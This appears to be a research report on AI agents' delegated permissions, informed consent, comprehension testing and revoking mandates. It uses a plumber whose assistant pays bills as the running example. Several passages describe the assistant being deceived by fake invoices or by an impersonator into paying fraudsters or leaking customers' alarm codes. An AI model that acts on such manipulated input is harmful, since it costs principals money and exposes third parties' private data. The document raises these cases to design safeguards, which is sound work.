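### Mandates that software can check

Much of the technical work on agents' permissions deals with records that a computer can check, and does not settle what the principal should see. Many services already use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act for a user without the user's password. The user approves a set of permissions, or "scopes", and the app receives a token that lists them.

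Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that such fixed lists suit agents badly, because an agent can come up with actions that nobody thought to list. They propose treating delegation as a contract, with conditions that software checks whenever the agent asks to act. One condition might be that the permission expires in ten seconds. Instead of listing actions, they would limit what the agent can access, for instance by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. An agent that passes part of the job to another agent could only pass on narrower powers than its own.

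A signed mandate adds a cryptographic signature to the terms. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses signed mandates to record what a user has authorised an agent to buy. The signature lets a shop or bank check that the user approved those exact terms and that nobody altered them afterwards. That could settle a dispute about what the plumber authorised. But it can't show whether the plumber understood the terms, because a mandate for "$500 per payment" would have a valid signature either way.

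Machine-readable terms could still make labels more accurate. If software writes the label from the same record that it enforces, the label is less likely to differ from the actual limits in the way it did with Claude's "Needs approval" setting. The plumber would read a few plain sentences based on the terms that the bank's computer processes.

This is harder for tools than for spending limits, because somebody has to work out what each tool can do. Yan, whose experiment sorted actions into spending, sending, deleting and reading, also built a program that assigns tools to categories based on their developers' descriptions. The program's main label matched human annotators' judgement for 90% of 100 tools it had not seen before, but its full set of action labels matched theirs for only 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so a typical set might be easier.

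The annotators also worked only from the descriptions, without running the tools or reading their code. If a developer describes a tool as "organises your inbox" but it also deletes messages, the program and the annotators could agree on the wrong label. App-store labels, which developers write for their own products, have sometimes been inaccurate.

### A label for the plumber's mandate

A label for the mandate the plumber originally approved might look like the one below. It assumes that the mailbox connection allows the assistant to delete messages, which the plumber never considered, and that the payment service blocks any payment above $500.

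| | What the label says | What makes it true |
|---|---|---|
| **Spend** | Up to $500 per payment without asking you. No daily or monthly limit. | The payment service enforces the limit |
| **Worst case in a day** | All the money your bank will let out. Twenty payments of $490 would cost you $9,800. | Arithmetic and the bank's own limits |
| **Whom it can pay** | Anyone it believes is a supplier. | The assistant's judgement |
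| **Send** | Email to anyone, from your address, without asking you. | The mailbox permission, but the assistant decides what to write |
| **Delete** | Any email, permanently. | The mailbox permission |
| **Read** | All your email, your calendar and your bank transactions. | The account permissions |
| **Cannot be undone** | Sent email and permanent deletions. You may not get payments back. | How email and banking work |
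| **Who else receives data** | The AI company, and anyone the assistant writes to or pays. | The company's terms and the assistant's behaviour |
| **How to stop it** | Press "Stop". This blocks new actions but does not reverse old ones. | A switch that the assistant cannot override |
| **Ends** | Never, unless you stop it. | The terms of the mandate |

A line on the label is exact when something other than the assistant enforces it. With a $500 limit, the payment service will reject a $501 payment however badly the assistant misjudges an invoice. Such lines give upper limits, so the plumber can't tell from them what to expect on a normal day, when the assistant might pay two bills and delete nothing.

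The line about whom the assistant can pay is much weaker. The plumber authorised payments to "suppliers", but the bank doesn't know who the plumber's suppliers are. Unless there is a fixed list, the assistant decides who counts as a supplier, and a convincing fake invoice might fool it. Without such a list, a label that said "pays your suppliers" would describe a limit that the bank can't enforce.

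The line about data has the same problem. A company can name the firms that process its users' data, but it can't say in advance whom the assistant will contact during a task, as in the restaurant booking case. The label could list "anyone the assistant writes to or pays", which is accurate, but the plumber would learn very little from it.

Some of these lines can become exact if the plumber gives the assistant a narrower mandate. A fixed list of suppliers turns the third line into a limit the bank can enforce. If the assistant may only draft emails, the fourth line no longer depends on its judgement about what to send. Filling in a label like this could also help the company, because a designer who can't put a number in the "worst case" line has found a limit missing from the product.

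Listing powers on separate lines can also hide what they allow in combination. Customers email the plumber their alarm codes and tell him where they keep the spare key. "Read all your email" and "send email to anyone" both look ordinary, but together they allow the assistant to send an alarm code to a burglar who poses as the customer. A worst case in dollars leaves this out, so the label also needs the line "It could send your customers' private details to anyone."

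Ten lines may not fit on a phone screen. Based on McDonald and colleagues' results, the first screen should show anything that could change the plumber's decision, starting with the worst cases, what cannot be undone and how to stop the assistant. The list of tools and the full contract can go underneath.

The controls belong on the first screen too. Lin (2026), in *Designing Consent*, randomly varied the cookie banners people saw while browsing the web for a week. People chose an option much less often when it took an extra click to reach, while changing the colours or order of the buttons made little difference. A "set a daily limit" button should therefore sit beside the $9,800, not in a settings menu.

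Many people in Lin's experiment closed the banner without choosing anything, and confusion about what that did was widespread. Lin calculates that, for banners on individual sites, people would be best off if all the options were visible and closing the banner accepted all cookies, which is what most people choose anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to a bank account, where an unwanted "yes" can cost thousands of dollars and an unwanted "no" only means another visit to the settings. If the plumber closes the label without answering, the assistant should get no access to the money.

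### Where food labels stop being a good model

The plumber made a mistake that shoppers make with food labels. Someone who reads "150 calories per serving" and eats the whole packet may have eaten four servings. Similarly, "$500 per payment" doesn't limit how much the AI could spend in a day, because the number of payments isn't fixed.

No one can measure a mandate the way a manufacturer measures the sugar in a cereal. One box of cereal is much like the next, but an assistant chooses its actions later, partly in response to emails from strangers. Even if tests produced an error rate, printing it in the same style as the $500 limit would misleadingly suggest that both were equally certain.

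The assistant can also change after the plumber has read its label. An update may alter how it interprets "supplier", and connecting another tool may give it a new way to send data. Food labels have never needed a way to show such changes, because cereal stays the same once it is in the box.

Shoppers also get a lot of practice, because they see the same table on every packet, and they can compare two products side by side. McDonald and colleagues thought standard formats might work better once people had learned where to look, and when they could compare several companies, but their experiment tested neither condition. A plumber may set up only one assistant in several years, and if every company designs its own label, each one will be unfamiliar.

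## How can one test whether people grasp consequences and do not just recall facts?

A plumber could repeat every line of such a label and still not see what it means for the firm's bank account. A test of understanding must therefore cover more than the wording, and whoever writes it first has to decide how much a principal needs to understand.

### How much understanding does consent require?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Informed Consent*, consent typically counts as sufficiently informed when a capable person has received full disclosure and "understands fully all that has been disclosed". Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent*, call this the standard view. They attribute a demanding version to Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's 1986 book on the subject, which requires people to understand every fact they themselves would consider relevant to their decision.

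Millum and Bromwich use two imaginary cases to reject the standard view. In the first, a researcher knows about two risks of a new drug, tells a volunteer about both, and adds that there may be others. In the second, she says the same but withholds a third risk she knows about. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, yet the consent seems valid only in the first. The difference must therefore be that the researcher took illegitimate control of the volunteer's decision by withholding a risk. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the main purpose of disclosure is to prevent such control, and that people can validly consent without understanding everything they are told.

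People giving consent have to understand that someone is asking for it, how to give or refuse it, and what they would be permitting. A patient who says yes to a request to draw blood after mishearing it as a question about traffic has not consented to having blood drawn. But a person can validly lend someone a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it.

These views lead to different tests. A tester who follows Millum and Bromwich would ask whether the plumber knows that pressing "Connect" gives real permission, how to refuse, and which actions the assistant may now take. A tester who follows Faden and Beauchamp would also ask about whatever else this plumber cares about, such as fraud, refunds or who sees the customers' records. People care about different things, so no fixed list of questions would suit everyone.

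Millum and Bromwich's requirement is modest for an injection, since most patients know what an injection is. It is more demanding for the plumber, who has to know that the assistant may make a second or even a twentieth payment on the same day. The chance that a fraudster receives one of those payments is a risk of the arrangement. They think a company that knows of this risk should disclose it if the plumber would expect to be told and might then decide differently. The plumber's consent could be valid even if the plumber didn't understand the warning.

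Valid consent doesn't always make it right to go ahead. Millum and Bromwich describe Billy, who is about to join a trial in which surgeons will implant a device in his brain. He stares out of the window, skims the form and asks nothing. He may know enough to give valid consent, but they agree that enrolling him seems wrong, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well. This duty is stronger when more is at stake, and it gives researchers a reason to test people's understanding of risks.

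Even experts find it hard to stick to a demanding standard. In a study by Beskow and Weinfurt (2019), cited by Millum and Bromwich, a panel agreed on the facts people must understand before they give samples to a biobank, a store of samples for research. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants had not understood all of these facts, even after a review and a second test. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who had missed them. The panel may have confused what people should be told with what they must understand, as Millum and Bromwich's argument suggests, or its members may have relaxed the standard once they saw how many people it would exclude.

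For delegation, it seems sensible to test every time whether the principal understands the limits of the mandate, and to add questions about risks as the stakes rise. A principal who lets an assistant sort receipts may need to answer only one question.

### What the existing tests ask

*Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* (Faisal, Wade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 148 studies of what people had understood when they agreed to take part in research. The most common instrument was the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire (QuIC), which takes about seven minutes. Its first part has 20 items about the person's own trial, which people answer with "agree", "disagree" or "unsure". The second part has 14 questions about how well they think they understand the trial, so researchers can compare their actual and perceived understanding.

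One item in the first part states that the treatment under study "has been proven to be the best treatment for my type of cancer". Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in trials, of whom 29% agreed with that statement and another 40% were unsure. In the same survey, 64% did not recognise that joining the trial carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

In the Deaconess Informed Consent Comprehension Test, an interviewer asks questions about the trial and scores the spoken answers, so people can't pick the right answer from a list. Different scorers largely agree (a correlation of 0.84). People's scores also correlate with their results on tests of intelligence and school skills, which Faisal and colleagues count as evidence that the comprehension test is valid. This correlation could also be a weakness, because a plumber who understands the mandate but explains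 it clumsily might score too low.

The MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research is also an interview, designed to help judge whether someone is able to decide about joining a study. It scores understanding separately from appreciation. The LIMSWiki entry *Informed Consent* defines understanding as taking in the relevant facts, while appreciation includes believing that they will affect oneself. A plumber who knows that fraudsters send fake invoices to small firms, but feels sure that none will ever reach this one, understands the risk without appreciating it. Appreciation is harder to score fairly because the plumber may have good reasons for feeling safe, so an interviewer would have to ask what they are.

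Researchers know little about how well most of these instruments work. Faisal and colleagues found 16 with some evidence of both reliability (giving consistent results) and validity (measuring what they are supposed to measure). Only three earned a high rating, and two of those do not involve asking the person anything. For one, a researcher spends nearly an hour scoring a recording of the recruitment conversation. The other is a checklist for observers, which its developers tested on scripted videos with actors. The third is a spoken questionnaire from The Gambia for people who may not be able to read. It takes 22 minutes, which is a long time for someone who wants to delegate a routine task such as paying invoices. The QuIC received a low rating, and Faisal and colleagues suspect that it is popular because it is quick.

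They also found that researchers use the word "understanding" for many things, including recall, knowledge and even satisfaction. Only 12 of the 148 studies tested people before they consented, when mistakes could still be corrected before enrollment. In 2006, Lindegger and colleagues compared people's ratings of their own understanding with a checklist, short scenarios and accounts in people's own words, and found that the level of understanding they measured depended on the method.

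### Remembering the words and remembering the point

The psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd distinguish two kinds of memory in their fuzzy-trace theory, which helps explain how someone can know the terms of an agreement and still misjudge it. Verbatim memory holds exact words and numbers, while gist memory holds the meaning a person took from them. People form both at once, but verbatim memory fades faster, and adults tend to rely on gist when they make decisions.

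Suppose a surgeon tells two patients that an operation carries a 2% risk of stroke. One remembers "2%" but doesn't know whether that is high. The other forgets the number but remembers "a small chance of something terrible". The second patient would do worse on a recall test but is probably better prepared to decide.

The plumber has perfect verbatim memory of the limit, "up to $500 per payment", but the wrong gist, "it can't lose me more than $500". A question about the payment limit tests only verbatim memory. A year later, the plumber may no longer remember whether the limit was $400 or $500, but this would hardly matter as long as the plumber knew that the assistant could make any number of payments.

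An answer about gist is harder to mark than a recalled number, because somebody has to decide which interpretation is right. "It's risky" and "it's fine for small bills" could both be fair summaries of the same mandate, and a company that wants customers would prefer the second. A tester can avoid this problem by asking about something that follows from the terms, such as whether anything limits total spending in a day.

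### Feeling informed and being informed

Asking people whether they understand is much quicker than testing them, but in the survey above, patients who felt better informed did not reliably know more. Among the 207 cancer patients who answered the QuIC, the correlation between knowledge and felt understanding was only 0.25. Their average knowledge score was 78 out of 100, while their median score for felt understanding was 89.

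The Romanian study *Understanding Informed Consent* asked 275 adults to read about an imaginary diagnostic procedure online. On average they answered 6.81 of eight questions correctly and rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5. Those averages don't suggest widespread overconfidence. But the correlation between the two measures was 0.35, which is too weak to judge a particular person's understanding from their own rating. The test itself may have weakened the correlation, because most people scored near the top and small differences between their scores could easily be luck.

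People did better on questions about the procedure's purpose and risks than on questions about what consent implies and what would happen if they refused. Only 65% answered the hardest question correctly. People who were willing to sign the form did not score significantly differently from those who weren't, so willingness to sign was not evidence of understanding.

Explaining something can make people notice what they don't know. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) in which participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Afterwards, they rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.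 It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities.

One likely reason is that people confuse being able to use a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) suggests. They may also count what they could easily look up as something they already know. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) warns that this illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to get.

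The plumber may judge fairly well whether the $500 limit is familiar, because it is a fact. If Rozenblit and Keil's results carry over, the plumber's confidence will be least reliable about how the assistant decides that an invoice is genuine, because that is a mechanism. This would be true even after months of using the assistant without trouble.

An AI can also make people feel that they understand more. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts of how AI models had reached predictions in seven situations, including credit risk and faults in circuit boards. Everyone saw the charts both with and without an explanation written by an OpenAI model. With the explanations, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

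People whose sense of understanding rose more also tended to trust the prediction more, and the rise in their sense of understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. This doesn't prove that one caused the other, since Truss and colleagues measured both with ratings and did not vary the sense of understanding separately.

The study did not objectively test understanding, so nobody knows whether people learned anything. Truss and colleagues say the explanations may have improved understanding or created an illusion of it, and they recommend comprehension checks and error-spotting tasks. Each explanation had six parts, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages that included one, which could be chance. They may have needed less time to work out the chart, or they may have skimmed the text and felt reassured that it was there.

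### Three questions for the plumber

A short test of the plumber's mandate could ask about a fact, a consequence and a new situation:

| Level | Question | Good answer | Revealing mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall** | What is the most the assistant can spend on one payment without asking you? | $500 | "$5,000" |
| **Consequence** | What is the most it could spend in a day without asking you? | Whatever the bank will let out | "$500" |
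| **Transfer** | A fraudster emails a false invoice for $480 that looks like one from your pipe supplier. What could happen? | The assistant could pay it without asking, and the money might not come back | "It would have to check with me first" |

The plumber would get the first question right and the second wrong. Answering "$500" to the second is a serious error even on Millum and Bromwich's modest view, because it misunderstands what the AI is permitted to do. A plumber who says "I'd have to work it out, but it can make as many payments as it likes" understands the permission and only needs help with the arithmetic.

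"$9,800" would also be wrong, since that is only the total for the example of twenty payments. Someone who gives it has probably memorised the example, so the tester should try a new case, for instance by asking whether the assistant could pay three different suppliers $450 each this afternoon.

To answer the third question, the plumber must combine three facts: the invoice is under the limit, the assistant judges who counts as a supplier, and it can mistake a stranger's email for a genuine bill. The question is about what *could* happen because nobody can be sure that the assistant would fall for this particular fake. An excellent answer would be "It might notice, but nothing in the settings would stop it from paying." The tester could then check appreciation by asking, "Could that happen to your firm, and how would you find out?" The plumber might reply that it could, but that checking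 the bank account every evening would catch it.

A person can fail the first question and pass the other two. Someone who has forgotten the exact limit, but knows that there is no daily cap and that a fake invoice could get through, understands the mandate better than someone who remembers only "$500". Combining the three answers into one score would therefore hide the most useful information.

No trial has tested these questions. One could test them by letting people set their own limits after answering. If the questions measure something useful, people who pass the second and third should choose limits closer to what they say they could afford to lose.

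### How far can guessing get someone?

Companies would probably like multiple-choice questions, because software can mark them. Applied Clinical Trials' *informed consent reading and understanding are not same* points out that a person who knows nothing can expect to get 20% right with five options per question, 25% with four and 33% with three. Multiple-choice questions also test whether people recognise the right answer, which is easier than producing it. A plumber who had never wondered about a daily limit might pick "no limit" just because the option suggests it.

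Suppose a test has five questions and the plumber must get at least four right. If *p* is the chance of guessing one question correctly, and the guesses are independent, the chance of passing is:

5 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The first part is the chance of exactly four right answers, and the second is the chance of five. The result depends heavily on the number of options and attempts:

| | Four options | True or false |
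|---|---|---|
| Guesses everything, one attempt | 1.6% | 18.8% |
| Guesses everything, passes at least once in ten fresh attempts | About 15% | About 87% |
| Knows three answers and guesses two, one attempt | 44% | 75% |

"Fresh" means that the person guesses anew each time. If the questions stay the same and the software shows which answers were wrong, the plumber can rule out those options. With four options per question, doing so guarantees a perfect score by the fourth attempt.

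The last row is the most realistic, because few people know nothing. A plumber who knows the $500 limit, the assistant's name and where to find the "Stop" button could have close to an even chance of passing by guessing the other answers, without understanding anything about daily totals or fraud. A plumber who knows four answers and gets only the daily total wrong passes without guessing. A right answer about the assistant's name should not make up for a wrong one about how much it can spend.

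Guessing also makes published results harder to interpret. In *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies and estimated that about 75% of participants understood the nature of their trial. If every study had used a single true-or-false question, and everyone who didn't know the answer had guessed, only 50% would have known it and another 25% would have guessed correctly. With a four-option question, 67% would have known the answer. But the studies used many different tests, so there is no simple way to correct the combined figure for guessing.

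These calculations assume that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but someone with a firm false belief doesn't. If the options for the daily total include $500, the plumber will choose it and get the question wrong. If they are $50, $100, $200 and "no fixed limit", the plumber may choose "no fixed limit" as the closest to $500 and be marked correct despite the misunderstanding. An empty box avoids this, because a plumber who believes the limit is $500 will type "500".

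## Can consent be kept up to date after the handover?

A plumber who answers all of those questions correctly in January may get them wrong in June if the assistant has gained new tools or the plumber has forgotten the terms. Biobanks have a similar problem. Donors sign consent forms years before anyone knows which studies will use their blood.

### How dynamic consent works

Many biobanks ask for broad consent, in which donors accept the biobank's rules and let it decide which researchers may use their samples. In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) propose an online interface through which donors can manage their consent over time. Donors can make separate choices for different kinds of research, for instance allowing universities but not companies to use their samples. When a new study comes up, the software finds the donors who have agreed to be approached and asks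 for their consent. Donors can change their choices at any time. Withdrawal from a biobank is often all or nothing, but with this interface donors can withdraw from one kind of research and stay in the biobank.

The design also encrypts each person's choices together with their data, so anyone who receives the data also receives the rules for using it. The plumber's version would be a page that lists everything the assistant may do and lets the plumber stop the payments while leaving the bookings running.

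### How often people change their choices

CHRIS, a health study in a rural valley in northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since 2011. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) explains that participants first fill in the consent form on a screen at the study centre. They must agree to some items, such as the storage of their samples. Participants can choose whether the study may share their data or contact them again, which health results they want to hear about, and what should happen to their samples if they die. They can change these choices later on a password-protected page or by phone.

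The research network Australian Genomics tested a web application called CTRL in a study of 600 people with heart conditions. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 78% of the users whose visits could be tracked logged in only once. Two further people registered and later withdrew from the whole study. *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Australian Genomics later extended the software to a programme that screened couples for the risk of having a child with a severe genetic condition.

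| | CHRIS | CTRL heart study | Couples' screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13,393 | 600 | 18,212 |
| Made detailed choices or registered to do so | All, as a condition of joining | 91 | 4,288 |
| Later changed a choice | 22 | 0 | 282 |

In CHRIS, about one in 600 people changed a choice, typically within three weeks of joining. The couples' programme had more changes, but few were changes of mind. Of its 1,785 changes, 80% replaced "unsure" with "yes" or "no", and only 9% changed a "yes" to a "no". About 60% came within an hour of the person's first answer.

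These low numbers could mean that people were content with their choices, or that they had forgotten the page existed. Two results from the couples' programme suggest that many people never considered the matter. On the main website, the detailed questions were on an optional page that people had to open from a menu, and 77% of users left them unanswered, mostly without opening the page. In another version, the questions came up during enrolment, and 87% of its 86 users answered them. This was not a randomised comparison, because most of the 86 had switched versions after technical trouble, but that trouble seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

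The timing of later changes supports this. In the week after receiving their test results, 42 people made 202 changes. After an email warning that choices would soon become final, 43 people made another 219. People seem to revisit their consent when something happens to them or a deadline approaches, though only about 1% of those who had made detailed choices changed them after the warning.

Neither platform has been shown to improve understanding. CTRL users knew no more about genomic testing than other participants, but people chose whether to register, and too few completed the questionnaires for a reliable comparison. The CHRIS team has not formally assessed understanding. Staff noticed that participants asked fewer questions after a film replaced most of the 20-minute explanation staff used to give, but this could mean either that participants understood more or that they had less opportunity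 to ask.

### Do repeated requests make consent routine?

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg objected in 2013 that dynamic consent would have people consenting "over and over again" to both serious and trivial developments. Kaye and colleagues summarise the objection as saying that this fails to respect donors who prefer a passive role and may tire people until their consent means less. *Pharmaceutical information systems and possible implementations of informed consent* explains that habit weakens consent, which protects people because they stop to compare a proposal with their own goals and values. Someone who clicks "agree" to install software usually skips that comparison and so loses the protection.

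Kaye and colleagues reply that dynamic consent doesn't force anyone to decide repeatedly. A donor can give broad consent, turn off updates, and become more involved years later. This answers the complaint about passive donors, but those who give broad consent and turn off updates are back to consenting once and hearing nothing more.

The CHRIS and CTRL teams also report that fatigue did not become a problem. However, the CTRL team contacted registered users only if they had left their choices blank or had asked for notices about data sharing. Fifty people received these notices, five of them twice, and none logged in afterwards. Haas and colleagues cite the fact that nobody switched the notices off as evidence against fatigue, but people who ignored the emails would also have left them on.

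The biobanks therefore haven't tested what happens when requests are frequent. With coding agents, refusals of dangerous commands became rarer as prompts piled up, which supports the objection from Steinsbekk and his co-authors. Dynamic consent avoids that objection only if requests are rare, so the main design problem is choosing when to ask.

### Why a mandate goes out of date

An AI agent changes with each new tool or update, unlike a blood sample, which stays much the same in the freezer while researchers find new uses for it. Once the company replaces the underlying model, three months of correct payments by the old model are weaker evidence of how the new one will handle payments.

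The firm's circumstances change as well. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the same authorisation may matter more on some days than on others, even when the task looks the same. A $500 payment that is harmless on most days could be a serious problem the day before wages are due.

The plumber's own knowledge may fade too. Someone who pays every bill by hand knows roughly what copper pipe costs and which supplier tends to bill twice. After a year of delegation, the plumber may no longer notice a wrong price, and so may be a worse judge of whether to renew the mandate than of whether to grant it a year earlier. This is a reason to schedule the first review early, while the plumber can still check the assistant's work.

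The low rate of changes in CHRIS is therefore a poor guide to how often principals need to revise a mandate. Donors probably lose little if they never revisit their settings, but a plumber who never revisits them could lose money every day.

### Pressing "Stop" when several agents have the work

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, make revocability part of their definition of the right to delegate, because users must be able to end an agent's access to their accounts. This is fairly simple with one agent. Suppose, though, that the plumber's assistant has passed the bills to a bookkeeping agent, which sends invoices to a third agent that reads them. The plumber presses "Stop" at noon on Tuesday:

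1. The bank and the email provider cancel the assistant's access, so it can't start payments or read new email.
2. The bookkeeping agent has its own permission at the bank. Unless someone cancels that too, it may go on paying bills on the assumption that the plumber still consents, a danger that Jenkins and colleagues describe.
3. The invoice reader also needs to hear about the change. If the bookkeeping agent is offline or can't pass on such messages, the reader carries on.
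4. A payment scheduled for Wednesday goes out unless someone cancels it at the bank.
5. The invoice reader still has copies of Monday's invoices, including customers' names and addresses.

One remedy is to prevent the chain from forming. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper about robots, proposes a consent record that lists the permitted actions, where and when they may happen, and what the person has ruled out. The record also states whether the robot may pass the permission on, and by default it may not. The paper does not yet model withdrawal, and it describes sending a stop signal through a working chain in real time as an open engineering challenge.

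Another remedy is to check permissions centrally. Ibrahim and Li note that the contents of an OAuth token stay fixed once a service has issued it. They propose a live record of who has delegated what to whom, which software would check whenever an agent asks to act. If the bank used such a record, the bookkeeping agent's next payment after its permission was withdrawn would fail, even if no message had reached the agent. The record would not stop actions that need no permission, such as emailing a supplier from the agent's own address.

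Short expiry times help when messages get lost. Suppose every permission lasts 15 minutes and only the agent above can renew it. The bookkeeping agent's permission might run until 12:15. If that agent issued the invoice reader a new permission just before then, the reader could continue until almost 12:30. A rule that no permission may outlast the one it came from would stop both agents by 12:15.

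Even a perfect stop signal works only on the future:

| What the plumber wants back | What "Stop" can do |
|---|---|
| Access to the mailbox and bank account | End it, if every agent's permission is cancelled |
| Wednesday's payment | Prevent it, if the bank cancels it in time |
| A payment already made | Nothing; the bank or supplier would have to return it |
| An email already sent | Nothing |
| Invoices another company has copied | Nothing; the plumber can ask for deletion but can't easily check |
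| What the assistant has stored about the firm | Nothing by itself; deletion is a separate and difficult step |

The last row draws on Jenkins and colleagues, who write that an agent's stored experiences are hard to separate from what it needs to operate. Biobanks face some of the same limits. *Patient Perspectives on Sharing Anonymized Personal Health Data* describes an early system in which a changed preference prevents further sharing of data. But CHRIS stores its blood samples itself and can destroy them when someone withdraws. The plumber has no such control over a copied invoice, so the decision about who may receive one has to come before the handover.

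### Could a formula decide when to ask again?

*Consent Chain Degradation* suggests calculating a score before each action and asking the person again if the score is too high. With the weights from its hospital example, the formula is:

score = 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × age of the consent + 0.2 × length of the chain + 0.2 × vagueness of the consent

Each factor runs from 0 to 1, and the robot asks again when the score exceeds 0.45. Suppose the bookkeeping agent wants to pay a bill under a 30-day mandate, with irreversibility rated at 0.6, the length of the chain at 0.4 (two steps out of a maximum of five) and vagueness at 0.3. The score starts at 0.38 and rises as the consent ages, passing 0.45 halfway through the eleventh day. From then on, the plumber would have to approve a payment that the agent could have made without asking a week earlier.

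The formula captures the idea that consent weakens with time and distance, but its result depends on ratings that nobody has measured. If irreversibility were rated 0.5 instead of 0.6, the date would move to day 17. The paper presents the score as a way to structure risk assessment and says the weights need empirical work.

It also always requires fresh consent for any action rated 0.7 or higher for irreversibility. That makes sense for a surgical incision, but if the plumber's payments and emails counted as irreversible, the assistant would again have to ask before every one. A few plain rules would suit the plumber better, because the plumber could also predict when they would apply.

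### A renewal schedule for the plumber

Take the bounded mandate from the decision aid, with a fixed list of suppliers, $500 per payment and $1,000 per day. Suppose a normal month has 40 payments totalling $10,000. The schedule might look like this, with assumed numbers of requests in the first year:

| When the plumber must decide | If the plumber doesn't answer | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to pay expires after 30 days, then every 90 | The assistant prepares payments but can't send them | 4 |
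| Permission to email and book expires every six months | The assistant only writes drafts | 2 |
| Someone adds a tool or an account | The addition stays off | 3 |
| The company replaces the model (three times) | The next five payments wait for approval | 15 |
| The assistant tries to make a seventh payment in one day, or to exceed $15,000 in a month | Payments pause | 2 |
| A supplier's bank details change | Payments to that supplier wait | 2 |

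The assistant may not pass work to other agents unless the plumber changes that setting. In every row, if the plumber doesn't reply, the assistant is left with less authority, so overlooking an email can't extend its mandate. Some bills may therefore go out late while the plumber is on holiday.

A new model gets a trial because asking "Do you agree to the new version?" would add a click without giving the plumber any useful information. But the trial is weak and would reveal only a very high error rate. By the same calculation as for the 120 payments in the decision aid, five correct payments in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%.

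Setting the spending rule to pause after fewer payments reduces losses but causes more false alarms. If the 40 payments fell at random over 20 working days, a pause at the fifth payment of the day would interrupt the plumber about once a month when nothing was wrong. A pause at the seventh would interrupt him about once in 11 months, or more often if bills bunch at the end of the month. The rule catches errors that the dollar limit misses. If a supplier's system kept resending a $60 bill, the assistant could pay it 16 times in a day under the $1,000 limit, but a pause at the seventh payment would stop it after six, or $360.

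When the permission to pay comes up for renewal, the screen should show what the assistant did alongside what it could have done: "It paid $10,000 last month. It could have paid $15,000 without asking you." The plumber could then renew the permission, lower the limit or stop the payments. I would leave out "ask me each time", because people in Yan's experiment mostly chose "ask" and then approved. Few people opened the optional page in the couples' programme, so the renewal request should appear somewhere the plumber already goes, perhaps alongside the quarterly tax return.

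Between renewals, the plumber could get a monthly report. *Expanding the boundaries of previously obtained informed consent in research* suggests a similar arrangement for medical data, in which people consent once, receive an email about each use, and can click a link to opt out of a particular study. Nobody had tried this, as far as its authors knew. The plumber's report could list the total paid to each supplier, any new recipients of email or data, and any work that other agents did, with a "not again" button beside each item. The amounts should come from the bank's records, because an assistant that had misread an invoice might repeat the mistake in its summary.

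Silence after a report can't count as renewed consent, as the fifty unanswered CTRL notices suggest, so the permission to pay also needs an expiry date.

The whole schedule produces 28 requests a year, compared with 480 if the plumber approved every payment. More than half come from the trials of new models, so a company that updated its model every month would raise the total to 73. The company could avoid that by limiting the trials to major updates, but it would then be deciding which updates are major.

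## Can an AI do the explaining and the checking?

Each request in that schedule is another chance for the plumber to misunderstand something, and no company will send a technician 28 times a year. An AI could explain each change and carry out the teach-back at any hour. Medical researchers have started testing chatbots on a similar task, explaining operations and studies to people deciding whether to consent to them.

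### Do patients understand more after using a chatbot?

Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*. In 28 of them, researchers evaluated chatbot-written text, such as consent forms or answers to common questions. Only five used AI in the consent process itself. Three of these five are randomised trials according to the review's text, but its table lists four.

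Dababneh and colleagues write that patients who used conversational AI understood more than those who went through ordinary consent, and they cite three of the four trials. Only one of the three tested understanding. *Comparison of artificial intelligence-assisted informed consent obtained before coronary angiography* (Aydin, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) studied patients about to have their first X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, some of whom went through the usual consent process while others used ChatGPT. Both groups were equally satisfied, but the ChatGPT group did better on a questionnaire about the risks. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P < .001), though the p-value doesn't show how large it was.

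The second trial used clinicians' impressions to measure understanding. In *Real-world utility of ChatGPT in pre-vasectomy counselling, a safe and efficient practice*, Chung, Sidhom and colleagues (2025) had nine men use ChatGPT before their appointment and compared them with nine who did not. Clinicians rated the first group's understanding at 8.8 out of 10 and the second group's at 6.7, but a clinician who knew which men had used ChatGPT might have rated them more generously. The first group's consultations were about three minutes shorter, not counting the time the men spent with the chatbot. The paper describes random assignment, but the registry entry, the University of Manitoba's *Utility of ChatGPT in Pre-vasectomy Counselling in an Office-based Setting*, lists the trial as non-randomised, with 40 planned participants.

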